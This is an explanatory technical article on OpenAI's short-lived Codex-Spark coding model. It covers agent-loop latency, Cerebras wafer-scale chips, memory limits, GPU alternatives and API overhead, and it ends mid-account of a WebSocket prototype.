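# GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark: OpenAI's fast coding model on Cerebras chips

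## What Codex-Spark was and where a coding agent's time goes

GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark (Codex-Spark) was a small language model for writing and editing computer code. OpenAI released it on 12 February 2026 as a research preview, an early version meant partly to show how developers would use it, and retired it that September. Its selling point was speed, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) put at more than 1,000 tokens per second. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, and a thousand of them make very roughly a hundred lines of code. Much of that speed came from the Wafer-Scale Engine 3 (WSE-3), an unusual processor that the chip company Cerebras makes from a whole silicon wafer.

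OpenAI opened Codex-Spark only to subscribers of ChatGPT Pro, a premium plan, and to a small set of "design partners", companies that could build it into their own products through OpenAI's programming interface (API). It handled only text, with a context window of 128,000 tokens, which is the most text it could take into account at once. Pro subscribers got a separate usage limit for it, so using it did not count against their ordinary allowance, and OpenAI warned them of queues at busy times. OpenAI promised wider access within weeks, but seven months later *OpenAI“去英伟达化”首个试验品退役，模型行业进入快速淘汰期* (吕, 2026) still described the model as open to Pro users only. That article, dated 12 September, reported that Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex at OpenAI, had announced that Codex-Spark would be shut down "next week", which points to the week of 14 September. Sottiaux's reasons were falling use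 and better models, according to *OpenAI关停史上最快模型* (新智元, 2026). One of the better models, the full-size GPT-5.6 Sol, had by then reached up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, according to *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026).

Codex-Spark ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which is software that lets a language model search files, edit them and run commands. Developers use Codex through an app, a command line or a code editor. The command-line version runs on the developer's own machine, as Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Codex can use different models. Codex-Spark was a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had released for Codex a week earlier, on 5 February. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) presented the larger model as suited to long tasks, offered it with paid ChatGPT plans, and said that it ran on Nvidia's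 GB200 NVL72 systems, which are racks of graphics processing units (GPUs), the usual chips for this kind of work. Codex-Spark was also the first product of a multi-year computing contract that OpenAI and Cerebras had announced in January.

OpenAI's large models could work alone for hours or days, while it intended Codex-Spark for a developer who stays at the keyboard, asks for a small change, looks at the result and asks for another. Whether a step takes two seconds or twenty matters little to someone who leaves an agent running overnight, but waiting is most of the experience for someone who sits and watches. The wait has several causes.

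### One failing test, step by step

Suppose an online shop should ship any order of 50 euros or more for free. An automatic test places an order of exactly 50 euros, finds a shipping charge on it, and fails. The mistake is one missing character: the code checks whether the total is greater than 50 when it should check for greater than or equal to 50. The developer types into Codex: "The free-shipping test fails. Fix it and run the test again." (The second half of the request matters, because Codex-Spark did not run tests by default.)

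Codex sends the model the request, along with standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model first reads all of this in a stage called *prefill*. The chip can process many of the input tokens at once because the whole input already exists. The model then writes its output in a stage called *decoding*, normally one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Decoding is therefore slower per token than prefill.

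The model then writes a command to search the project for the word "shipping". Codex runs the search on the developer's computer and sends the list of matches back to the model as a new request. The model writes a command to open one of the matching files, and Codex sends back the contents. The model writes the correction, Codex applies it, and the model calls for the test. Codex runs the test and reports that it passed, and the model writes a sentence telling the developer what it changed. This cycle, in which the model calls a tool and receives the result, is the *agent loop*. Adding one character takes five requests in this example. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*, by the OpenAI engineers Yu and Nathan (2026), explains that a real bug takes dozens of requests, which can add up to minutes of waiting.

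Two measurements describe the speed of a single request. *Time to first token* is the wait between sending the request and seeing the first piece of the reply. It includes network travel, any queue, the prefill and the first step of decoding. *Generation speed* is the number of output tokens per second that one user receives once the reply starts. The total wait depends mostly on generation speed for a long reply and on time to first token for a short one. The search command in the example might be 30 tokens long, which takes about half a second at 65 tokens per second and 0.03 seconds at 1,000. If the first token takes a whole second to arrive, the developer waits about 1.5 seconds at the lower speed and 1.0 at the higher, even though generation is about 15 times faster. An agent loop contains many such short replies.

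A coding agent also generates some long outputs that the developer may never see. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, so a one-character fix can easily use a few thousand tokens. Those tokens take as long to decode as any others.

### OpenAI's formula for the length of a task

To compare Codex-Spark with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI needed the duration of whole tasks, and it estimated this with a sum:

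$$\text{duration} = \frac{\text{output tokens}}{\text{generation speed}} + \frac{\text{prefill tokens}}{\text{prefill speed}} + \text{tool time} + \text{network overhead}$$

OpenAI called generation speed "sampling speed." Each term is a total for all the requests in the task. Tool time is the time spent on searches, edits and test runs. Network overhead is the time spent sending requests and replies between Codex and the model.

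The table illustrates these terms with a bug somewhat harder than the shipping charge. Its numbers are invented except for the two generation speeds. Developments Today's *Why Faster Agent Loops Matter* relays OpenAI's statement that its earlier flagship models ran at about 65 tokens per second through the API, and that the target for Codex-Spark was more than 1,000. The prefill count includes only text that is new to the model, assuming the service keeps its intermediate results for the rest in a store called the KV cache.

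| Part of the task | Invented quantity | At 65 tokens per second | At 1,000 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | 6,500 output tokens | 100 s | 6.5 s |
| Prefill | 40,000 tokens at 10,000 per second | 4 s | 4 s |
| Tools | searches, edits and test runs | 20 s | 20 s |
| Network overhead | 12 requests at 0.5 s each | 6 s | 6 s |
| **Whole task** | | **130 s** | **36.5 s** |

Generation becomes about 15 times faster, but the whole task becomes only 3.6 times faster. The other three terms total 30 seconds in both columns, so even with instant generation the task would still take 30 seconds, which is 4.3 times faster than at the start. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that stays the same limits the gain from speeding up the rest.

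Each further increase in generation speed therefore saves less time than the one before. On 21 February, nine days after the release, Sottiaux announced in a post quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) that Codex-Spark had become about 30% faster and now ran at over 1,200 tokens per second. In the invented task, going from 1,000 to 1,200 tokens per second shortens decoding from 6.5 seconds to 5.4. The developer saves about one second out of 36.5 and would probably not notice.

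How much a speed of 1,000 tokens per second helps therefore depends heavily on the task. If the project in the table had a slow test suite, so that the tools took two minutes instead of 20 seconds, the faster chip would cut the total from 230 seconds to 136.5, making the task 1.7 times faster. The tests run on the developer's computer, so a faster chip in OpenAI's data centre doesn't speed them up. In contrast, the time to write a web page from scratch, with 20,000 tokens of output and only five seconds of everything else, would drop from 313 seconds to 25, making that task more than 12 times faster.

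Small delays also matter more when decoding is faster. Network overhead is six seconds in both columns, which is under 5% of the wait in the slow column and 16% in the fast one. Half a second per request is easy to overlook when decoding takes a minute and a half. While training Codex-Spark, OpenAI found that the model's speed was only part of the delay, and it then reworked the software between Codex and the model.

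The table holds prefill speed constant to isolate the effect of faster decoding. A different chip would probably change prefill speed too, and OpenAI's formula includes it as a separate variable.

The formula gives only estimates, and measured times may differ. It assumes each step starts after the previous one ends, so it overstates the wait wherever Codex can do two things at once. It also leaves out time spent in a queue, which OpenAI had told users to expect when demand was high. Finally, it takes the number of output tokens as given, but a smaller model may make more mistakes than a larger one and need more attempts. Those attempts would add tokens, tool time and network overhead, offsetting some of the time saved by the faster chip.

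The formula also leaves out the time a developer spends reading. People read about five or six tokens per second, so text at 65 tokens per second already arrives much faster than anyone can follow it. Increasing the speed to 1,000 tokens per second finishes the edit sooner, so the developer can type the next instruction sooner.

### Speed for one user and output for everyone

"Tokens per second" can mean the speed one user receives or the total a chip produces for all its users together. Engineers often call the total *throughput*, and TechInformed's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a real-time coding model* calls the figure "a throughput measure". But OpenAI's 1,000 tokens per second only makes sense as the speed for one user. A total of 1,000 would not be worth announcing, since 16 users at 65 tokens per second each already add up to 1,040.

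The two quantities trade off against each other because of how chips do decoding. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers fixed by training) out of memory, and on most hardware this takes up much of the time. The chip can then use those parameters to produce the next token for one user or for each of forty users. Serving forty users in one pass, called *batching*, spreads the time spent reading parameters over forty tokens. But the pass takes longer because the chip has more arithmetic to do and must also read every user's KV cache, so each user gets tokens less often.

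Some more invented numbers illustrate the tradeoff. A chip serving one user might generate 150 tokens per second. With forty users in a batch, it might generate 60 per second for each of them, or 2,400 in total. Each user then waits two and a half times as long for the same text, but the operator has 16 times as many tokens to sell from the same machine. A company with hundreds of millions of users and not enough chips therefore has reason to prefer the large batch, even though the developer with the failing test would rather have the chip to herself.

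OpenAI addressed this trade-off briefly in its announcement. It said that GPUs "deliver the most cost effective tokens for broad usage", that Cerebras chips were better for work that needed an extremely short wait, and that a single job could use both. It gave neither a cost per token on the WSE-3 nor the number of Codex-Spark users that one chip could serve at full speed. The closest thing to evidence is the terms of access. OpenAI explained the separate usage limit by the specialised hardware, and kept the preview to Pro subscribers while it worked with Cerebras to add data-centre capacity. Those terms would be consistent with a chip that is fast for each user and expensive to share, but equally with a new installation that did not yet have many chips.

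## How a wafer-sized chip generates text faster

Even when a GPU serves only one user, its memory usually limits how fast it can generate text. A language model's parameters, or weights, are far too large for the fast memory inside the GPU, so they sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), separate chips mounted beside the processor. With a single user, reading the weights from HBM for each new token takes much longer than the arithmetic, so the processor mostly waits for data.

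This gives a simple bound:

$$\text{tokens per second for one user} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes read per token}}$$

Memory bandwidth is how much data a chip can read from its memory each second. The amount it must read per token depends on how many weights the model uses and how many bytes each weight takes up. A *dense* model uses all its weights for every token. A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many alternative blocks of weights and uses only a few of them for each token, so the chip reads only those. Cerebras gives the example of a dense model with 70 billion weights in the May 2026 prospectus for its stock-market listing. At two bytes per weight, a GPU has to move 140 GB of data to write one token.

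Suppose a model reads 20 GB per token. Nvidia's B200 GPU can read 8 terabytes (8,000 GB) per second from its HBM, so it can generate at most 8,000 ÷ 20 = 400 tokens per second. Better software can't raise that limit for a single B200 unless it gets more than one token from each pass through the weights, as speculative decoding (discussed below) can. The WSE-3 reads its memory at 21 petabytes (21 million GB) per second, which gives a limit of about a million tokens per second. Nobody has come near that speed, so something other than memory bandwidth must limit the WSE-3.

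### One processor from a whole wafer

Chip factories normally print many copies of a chip on a disc of silicon, the wafer, and then cut them apart. Cerebras keeps the wafer in one piece, trimmed to a square about 21.5 cm on each side. The prospectus compares the result with a B200, which consists of two pieces of silicon in one package:

| | WSE-3 | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon area | 46,225 mm² | about 1,600 mm² |
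| Transistors | 4 trillion | 208 billion |
| Memory on the chip (SRAM) | 44 GB | about 0.18 GB |
| Bandwidth of the memory that holds the weights | 21,000 TB/s | 8 TB/s |

The WSE-3 has 900,000 cores, small processors that each do a share of the arithmetic. Each core has about 49 kilobytes of SRAM, a fast kind of memory, right next to its arithmetic circuits. The chip's memory bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second is the total when all the cores read from their SRAM at once. A B200 also has SRAM, which is much faster than its HBM, but 0.18 GB is far too little to hold a large model. Cerebras advertises 2,625 times the B200's memory bandwidth. This compares the WSE-3's SRAM with the B200's HBM, which is reasonable because that is where each chip keeps the weights. Cerebras also advertises that the WSE-3 is 58 times larger than a B200 chip, but this counts only one of the B200's two pieces.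 The ratio is about 29 for the whole package.

Other companies cut their wafers up partly because the machines that print chips can only expose about 858 mm² at a time. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the WSE-3 as a grid of 84 identical exposures, 12 by 7. On an ordinary wafer, the narrow strips between exposures stay empty because the saw cuts there. Cerebras and its manufacturer, TSMC, run wires across these strips so that the 84 areas work as one chip.

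The other reason is defects. Every wafer has some flaws, and the larger a chip is, the more likely it is to contain one. Manufacturers usually throw a flawed chip away or sell it as a cheaper model, but a chip the size of a wafer would practically never be flawless. Cerebras therefore makes the cores very small and includes spares. According to Xie and colleagues, each wafer has 970,000 cores, of which Cerebras enables 900,000. A flaw disables one core, and the wiring between cores bypasses it. Makers of memory chips had long used spare parts in this way, but Cerebras believes it was the first to build processors like that. This adds expense, because Cerebras orders a special version of the upper wiring layers for each batch of wafers, but nearly every wafer ends up good enough to use.

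A single wafer also draws about 25 kilowatts, all of which turns into heat, so Cerebras had to develop its own power supply and water cooling. Xie and colleagues estimate that the bare wafer costs around $20,000. They estimate that all the parts of a CS-3, the machine that houses one wafer, cost about $450,000, including a companion server with extra memory.

### The path of one token through the wafer

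Before the service starts, the operator loads the weights into the cores' memory, where they stay. A language model consists of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes it to the next. On the wafer, each layer occupies its own region of cores. Every core in the region multiplies its part of the list by the weights in its own memory. The cores then pass their partial results from neighbour to neighbour, add them up and send the sums to the next layer's region. After the last layer, the system picks a token and feeds it back into the first layer, and the process repeats.

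One token has to finish this trip before the next can start, so the time per token is the total time of all the steps. At 1,000 tokens per second, the trip can take at most one millisecond, or about 21 microseconds (millionths of a second) per layer for a model with 48 layers.

Arithmetic takes up very little of this time. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so the hypothetical 20 GB model needs about 40 billion operations per token at one byte per weight. Cerebras advertises 125 petaflops for the WSE-3, or 125 million billion operations per second. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this figure is for sparse arithmetic, in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and that Cerebras has published no figure for dense arithmetic. Xie and colleagues estimate 15.6 petaflops for dense arithmetic, assuming that Cerebras's figure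 counts on skipping seven of every eight operations. At that rate, 40 billion operations take 2.6 microseconds, which would allow almost 400,000 tokens per second. Arithmetic is therefore a tighter limit than memory on the wafer, the reverse of a GPU, but the limit is still far too high to explain speeds of one or two thousand tokens per second.

*WaferLLM* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes custom software for running language models on the WSE-2, the previous generation of the chip, which has 850,000 cores and a bandwidth of 22 petabytes per second. The first test timed the basic step of decoding, which multiplies a list of numbers by a large table of weights. With a table of about 32,000 rows and columns, the WSE-2 took 2.03 microseconds and an Nvidia A100, a GPU from the same manufacturing generation, took 1,231 microseconds. The wafer was therefore 606 times faster, although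 its bandwidth advantage had suggested about 7,000 times. Communication between cores explains most of the difference.

At two bytes per weight, the table takes up about 2.1 GB, so the A100 read it at about 1.7 terabytes per second, close to the 2 terabytes per second its HBM can deliver. The WSE-2 read it at about 1 petabyte per second, a twentieth of its rated speed. He and colleagues attribute the WSE-2's shortfall to cores that cannot fully read and calculate at the same time, cores near the edge that have too little to do, and the time messages need to cross the wafer.

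The time messages take to cross the wafer limits how fast it can generate text. A core on the WSE-2 can pass a small message to its neighbour in one clock cycle, just under a nanosecond, and the chip is roughly 900 cores wide, so a message crosses it in about 0.8 microseconds. But the cores have to combine partial results several times in every layer of the model. If a model has 48 layers and each needs five trips across the wafer, the trips alone take about 0.2 milliseconds per token. That caps the speed at around 5,000 tokens per second, even if reading and arithmetic take no time. This is a rough illustration, because good software keeps most messages short, but the order of magnitude is right.

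It also explains why extra cores made decoding slower in the same experiments. When He and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on blocks of 420 by 420 cores, it generated 2,700 tokens per second. On blocks of 660 by 660, it generated only 2,243, because messages had to travel further. Prefill sped up with more cores because it has much more arithmetic to divide among them.

For complete runs with 4,096 tokens in and 4,096 out, He and colleagues measured 2,480 tokens per second on the WSE-2 and 78 on one A100 with Llama 3 8B. With Llama 2 13B, the figures were 1,848 and 48. The wafer was 32 to 39 times faster and generated 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens for the same energy. Part of the shortfall from 606 times comes from the small memory of each core. Since a layer can't spread efficiently over the whole chip, different layers have to be placed in different regions, and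 most regions are idle while one works. He and colleagues estimate that this idle time cut their use of the chip by a factor of five. Their measurements are the best academic evidence on wafer-scale inference, but they come from an older wafer, an older GPU and experimental software, so they are a poor guide to the WSE-3's exact lead over current GPUs.

The wafer helps much less with prefill. During prefill, a chip uses each weight for many input tokens at once, so it reads the weights less often per token, and a GPU's slower memory doesn't slow it much. In the test that resembles prefill, the WSE-2 was only about 8 times faster than the A100 and used more than three times as much energy. Cerebras also states in its prospectus that its advantage is larger in decoding, and it has begun to pair its wafers with other companies' chips. In July 2026, AMD (2026) announced a joint system that combines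 its GPUs with Cerebras wafers, using the wafers for fast token generation.

### What fits into 44 gigabytes

The wafer's weakness is its small memory capacity. Its 44 GB is a lot of SRAM, but a single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPU has 288 GB of HBM. The wafer also needs room for both the model's weights and the KV cache of every active conversation.

The KV cache exists because a model looks back at earlier tokens whenever it writes a new one. For each earlier token, every layer keeps two lists of numbers, called the key and the value, so that the model need not calculate them again. A layer usually has several sets of these lists, one for each *key-value head*. The total size is:

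$$\text{bytes} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head size} \times \text{bytes per value} \times \text{tokens}$$

The 2 stands for the key and the value, and the head size is the length of each list. For example, a model with 48 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128 that stores each number in one byte needs 2 × 48 × 8 × 128 = 98,304 bytes, or about 98 kilobytes, per token. A conversation of 131,072 tokens, roughly the maximum that Codex-Spark accepted, needs 12.9 GB.

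If this model has 20 GB of weights, a wafer has 24 GB left over, which is enough for only one full-length conversation. The Blackwell Ultra GPU would have room for 20. Shorter conversations need proportionally less memory, so the wafer could hold about 30 conversations of 8,000 tokens each. But coding agents produce long conversations because they keep sending the model files, search results and test reports. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from Codex, Claude Code and similar tools, and the median input was around 96,000 tokens.

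The cache also adds to the data the chip reads for every token, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains. In the example, a full-length conversation raises the total from 20 GB to 32.9 GB per token, which lowers the B200's maximum speed from 400 tokens per second to 243. The WSE-3 has bandwidth to spare, so the main problem with long conversations is that they fill its memory.

The placement of the cache on the wafer limits how many tokens a model can generate. GPU software adds each new token's keys and values at the end of the cache. On a wafer, that puts all the new data on the same row of cores, which soon runs out of memory while the rest of the chip has space. Each core on the WSE-2 has 48 kilobytes. With this method, He and colleagues could generate at most 382 tokens with Llama 3 8B. When they had the cores shift older data to neighbouring rows as new data arrived, the maximum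 rose to about 137,500.

Cerebras can move caches that are not in use to the companion server, which has 6 terabytes of ordinary memory. But the wafer's external connection carries only 150 GB per second, so bringing back a 12.9 GB cache takes about 86 milliseconds. That delay is acceptable at the start of a request, where it lengthens the time to first token, but it would be far too long between tokens.

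More SRAM will be hard to add, too. The WSE-3 uses manufacturing technology a full generation newer than the WSE-2's, but its capacity rose only from 40 GB to 44 GB because SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. In August 2026 Cerebras announced a faster version, the WSE-3 Turbo, which also has 44 GB. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the company plans to stack ordinary memory on top of a later wafer.

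### Splitting a model across wafers

The outside connection is also too slow for the wafer to keep the weights elsewhere and fetch them as needed. Fetching 20 GB of weights for each token through a 150 GB per second link would take 0.13 seconds, so the wafer would generate only seven or eight tokens per second, far fewer than a GPU. All the weights therefore have to be on a wafer before generation begins, and a model too big for one wafer needs several.

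Widening the link is difficult because Cerebras prints the chip in 84 exposures, which must be identical for the wires between them to line up. To add connections at the edge of the wafer, Cerebras would have to put the same circuits into every exposure. Most of those circuits would be in the middle of the wafer, where they would take up space and connect to nothing.

Cerebras therefore splits large models by layers. Xie and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 70B, which needs 140 GB at two bytes per weight and runs on four wafers. The model has 80 layers, so an even split puts 20 on each wafer. The first wafer runs its layers and sends the resulting list of numbers to the second, and so on, in what engineers call a *pipeline*. The list is only about 16 kilobytes, so the narrow link can easily carry it. Er, writing for Cerebras, says the pipeline "scales smoothly with model size".

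Splitting a model across a few wafers only slightly slows generation for a single user. According to *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026), a message between two CS-3 machines takes about 5 microseconds. With four wafers, including the return to the first, the transfers add 20 microseconds to each token, which is 2% of the time available at 1,000 tokens per second. With 40 wafers they add 200 microseconds, or 20%, which is enough to reduce speed noticeably.

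Cost is a bigger problem, because a token can only be on one wafer at a time. With a single user, three of the four wafers in the example are idle. To keep all four busy, the operator needs at least four conversations at different points in the pipeline. These conversations hardly slow one another down, unlike those that share a batch on a GPU, but each needs its own KV cache. Four wafers hold 176 GB, and the weights of Llama 3 70B leave 36 GB of that for caches. At two bytes per value, the cache for one conversation of 131,072 tokens with this model takes up 43 GB, so the operator has to limit the length of conversations, compress the caches or buy more wafers.

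Very large models are expensive to run on these chips. Xie, Shan and Chu calculate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, needs about 20 CS-3 machines to run with its full context of a million tokens, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. They estimate that the 40 machines would require more than $20 million and one megawatt of power. The equipment would cost about $80,000 per simultaneous request. In the earlier SemiAnalysis article, Xie, Nanos and Kan estimate that the price of 24 CS-3 machines would also buy five racks of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. Those GPUs would have about 100 terabytes of memory in total, compared with about 1 terabyte on the wafers.

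A small model was a natural first product for OpenAI to put on Cerebras hardware because it needs few wafers and leaves more of their memory for users. OpenAI did not disclose Codex-Spark's size, so outsiders can't calculate how many wafers one copy needed or how many developers could share it. Cost limits model size on this hardware more than technical feasibility does, since the full-size GPT-5.6 Sol later ran on Cerebras wafers too.

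### Getting more speed out of GPUs

A company that already owns thousands of GPUs can also make them serve individual users faster. The easiest way is to put fewer users in each batch, but this lowers total output. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) reports that in one configuration, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's total output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. Each token therefore took about 30 times as much GPU time.

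Anthropic may have been selling something of this kind with the fast mode for its model Claude Opus 4.6, introduced in February 2026, a few days before OpenAI released Codex-Spark. In *Fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 is now in preview* (2026), GitHub promised up to 2.5 times the normal output speed with the same intelligence. The fast mode cost up to six times the standard rate, or $150 instead of $25 for a million output tokens, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. Using data from the model marketplace OpenRouter, Xie, Nanos and Kan found that the standard mode produced about 40 tokens per second and the fast mode at first produced more than 100. By May, the fast mode had slowed to about 70, or 1.75 times the standard speed.

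Anthropic has not published how the mode works. The developer Goedecke infers that it uses small batches. The price is consistent with this, since small batches produce fewer tokens per chip and the provider has to charge more for each one. But this is a guess, and other methods could produce the same speeds and prices. Anthropic's customers got the full Opus 4.6 at perhaps 100 tokens per second, while OpenAI's got a smaller model at 1,000.

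Another method is to split the model over several GPUs that all read their parts at the same time. Each GPU holds a slice of every layer, and after each step they exchange partial results. This requires much faster connections between chips than the Cerebras pipeline, in which the wafers work one after another. Eight B200s together read 64 terabytes per second. Shan and colleagues apply the bandwidth bound to GLM-5, an open mixture-of-experts model that requires reading about 21 GB per token at four bits per weight, and get a ceiling of 3,047 tokens per second.

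Real systems fall far short of this ceiling. The fastest run that Shan and colleagues recorded on eight B200s reached 494 tokens per second. It used eight bits per weight rather than four, which doubles the data read from memory and halves the ceiling to about 1,500, so the GPUs reached only a third of the speed their memory allowed. The cause resembles the one on the wafer. A GPU normally runs a model as thousands of small programs in sequence, and each takes time to start, stop and wait for the other GPUs. These pauses are negligible at 40 tokens per second, but at several hundred they make up much of the time. The record run used TileRT, software that merges the small programs into one that runs continuously. Ordinary software reached at most 256 tokens per second, even at four bits per weight.

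In *Two Leaps to 1000 Tokens/s on a 1T-Parameter Model*, TileRT's developers report the much higher speed given in the title. If they can sustain that speed in everyday use, GPUs can match Codex-Spark's advertised speed while running a very large model. However, in the version Shan and colleagues tested, a group of eight GPUs could serve only one request at a time. A company can still switch those GPUs back to ordinary work when demand for fast answers falls, and Shan and colleagues see this flexibility as the main argument against buying special chips.

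The last method, *speculative decoding*, gets around the bandwidth limit by producing several tokens per pass. A small, fast draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all together, much as it processes input during prefill, so it reads its weights only once. The large model keeps the predictions before the first one it rejects and adds one token of its own, and then the process repeats. With the right acceptance rule, the output follows exactly the same probabilities as the large model's normal output, so there is no loss of quality.

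If the draft model guesses $k$ tokens and the large model accepts each with probability $a$, the average number of tokens per pass is

$$\frac{1 - a^{k+1}}{1 - a}$$

If each of four guesses has an 80% chance of being right, a pass produces about 3.4 tokens on average. The real gain is smaller because the draft model takes time too. Guessing works well for code because much of it consists of brackets, repeated names and standard phrases that a small model can predict. Some large models have extra parts that do the guessing, which is called multi-token prediction. According to a summary on the forum SemiWiki, SemiAnalysis found this technique essential for keeping GPU costs reasonable at 125 to 167 tokens per second per user.

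Speculative decoding helps on wafer-sized chips as well as on GPUs, because it reduces the number of passes through the model's layers. Cerebras offers to train draft models for its customers.

### Cerebras's claim of "up to 15 times"

In its prospectus, Cerebras claims to be "up to 15 times faster" than leading GPU-based services. The claim is based on Llama 3.3 70B, which Cerebras ran at 2,457 tokens per second in April 2026. The fastest of four large cloud services, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's, ran it at 164 tokens per second, and the slowest at 62. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measured the cloud services, but Cerebras measured its own speed.

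Another chart in the same prospectus shows a much smaller lead. On GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, Cerebras reached 1,735 tokens per second and the large cloud services reached between 241 and 458, so Cerebras was about 4 to 7 times faster. The lead is probably smaller because GPT-OSS-120B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 5 billion parameters for each token, while Llama 3.3 70B is dense and uses all 70 billion. A GPU therefore has far less to read per token, and the wafer's bandwidth gives less of an advantage. Most large models released in 2025 and 2026 are mixtures of experts, so the smaller lead is the better guide to how Cerebras compares on them.

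The comparison is also between services, and cloud companies generally choose batch sizes that keep costs down, so their speeds don't show the most that a GPU can do. For dense models, though, the bandwidth limit supports Cerebras's advantage. Eight B200s that read Llama 3.3 70B at two bytes per weight cannot exceed 457 tokens per second, and even at half a byte per weight the limit is about 1,830. Only speculative decoding could take them to 2,457.

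The measurements by He and colleagues are hard to compare directly with the claim because they test the older wafer against one older GPU. Both suggest that the wafer is a few times to a few dozen times faster, far less than the 2,625-fold difference in bandwidth. On a 72-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues estimated about 840 tokens per second from tests on some of its layers, a third of what Cerebras reports for Llama 3.3 70B. The newer chip, better software and perhaps speculative decoding could account for the gap.

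In August 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI retired Codex-Spark, Cerebras raised its claimed speed advantage over GPUs from 15 times to 30 times. The new figure is for the WSE-3 Turbo, which has twice the clock speed and memory bandwidth of the WSE-3 (AI Infra Summit, 2026). By then Cerebras had a competitor in NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX, which also relies on SRAM for speed but consists of many small chips. Artificial Analysis measured the LPX at 3,431 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, a model less than half the size of Llama 3.3 70B, with 100,000 tokens of context. Cerebras's multiples are relative to GPUs, so they don't show how the wafer compares with chips like the LPX.

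## Removing the delays around the model

Before a request from Codex reaches the chip that runs the model, it goes through the Responses API, the interface through which Codex and outside software use OpenAI's models. Ordinary servers there validate the request, find the right model, convert the text into tokens and run safety classifiers, which are automatic checks for forbidden content. After the model replies, they handle remaining tasks such as billing. In OpenAI's duration formula, all this work can only count as network overhead, although much of it has little to do with the network.

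At 1,000 tokens per second, this overhead could become the longest part of the wait. Suppose a task takes 30 requests, the model writes 200 tokens in reply to each, and each request adds half a second of overhead. The number and size of the requests are invented, and the table leaves out time spent on prefill and tools.

| | 65 tokens per second | 1,000 tokens per second | 1,000 tokens per second, 80% less overhead |
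|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding 6,000 tokens | 92 s | 6 s | 6 s |
| Overhead of 30 requests | 15 s | 15 s | 3 s |
| **Total** | **107 s** | **21 s** | **9 s** |

By Amdahl's law, decoding 15 times faster makes this task only 5 times faster, because the developer still spends 15 of the 21 seconds waiting for servers that don't run the model. Cutting that overhead by 80%, the reduction OpenAI reported at the launch, makes the task about 12 times faster than with the slow model and the full overhead. The same cut would also have saved 12 seconds with the slow model, but that is only 11% of the 107-second wait.

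### Resending the conversation with every request

Part of the overhead grew as a task went on. The Responses API treated each request from Codex as independent, so Codex had to send the entire conversation every time. In the free-shipping example, the fifth request contained the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the developer's message, the search and its matches, the contents of the file, the correction, and the test call and its report. Only the test call and its report were new, but the servers processed the entire request.

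If the first request has size $s$ and each later one is larger by $d$, then $n$ requests together send

$$n s + d\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

The second term grows with the square of the number of requests. InfoQ's *Stateful Continuation for AI Agents* describes a test in which request size grew from 2 kilobytes to 38 over ten requests, or about 4 kilobytes per request. At that rate, a task with 30 requests would send 1,800 kilobytes in total, compared with 118 if it sent each piece only once.

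Bolin acknowledged this growth in January 2026 and explained why OpenAI accepted it. The API already had an option, `previous_response_id`, that let a program refer to an earlier response instead of sending it again, but it required OpenAI to store the conversation, which OpenAI may not do for customers with a Zero Data Retention arrangement. Independent requests were also simpler for anyone operating the API. Running the model generally cost much more than the network traffic, so OpenAI concentrated on reducing that cost.

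It did this with *prompt caching*, which is easy to confuse with the later changes to the API. The service keeps the KV cache from one request and reuses it if the next input begins with exactly the same text. Bolin mentions a bug in which Codex listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order, so the beginnings no longer matched and the model had to process the text again. Prompt caching only avoids repeated work by the model. The API's servers still have to receive, check and convert the whole conversation before the model can start.

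### The first sprint and the overnight prototype

Around November 2025, OpenAI began a sprint to reduce the time a single request takes. Its engineers kept tokens and model settings in memory, so the servers repeated less of the work of converting text to tokens in long conversations. They sent requests directly to the inference service, bypassing intermediate services such as one that helped process images. They also made some of the safety classifiers faster. Time to first token improved by close to 45%, according to Yu and Nathan, but the overhead was still too large for Codex-Spark, mainly because the servers still processed the conversation history again for each request.

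The engineers therefore chose WebSocket, a standard kind of internet connection that stays open and lets both sides send messages at any time. They had also considered gRPC, another system for two-way communication, but WebSocket let developers keep the existing format for inputs and outputs.

An engineer on the Codex team produced the first prototype by leaving a Codex agent running overnight. The prototype treated an entire task as one long response. When the model called for a tool, the server paused the generation loop and sent the call over the open connection to the developer's computer. Codex ran the tool there and sent back the result. The server added the result to the text, and the model continued writing. OpenAI's servers already handled web searches in much the same way, pausing to fetch results from a search service before continuing. The prototype extended this to tools on the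 developer's machine.

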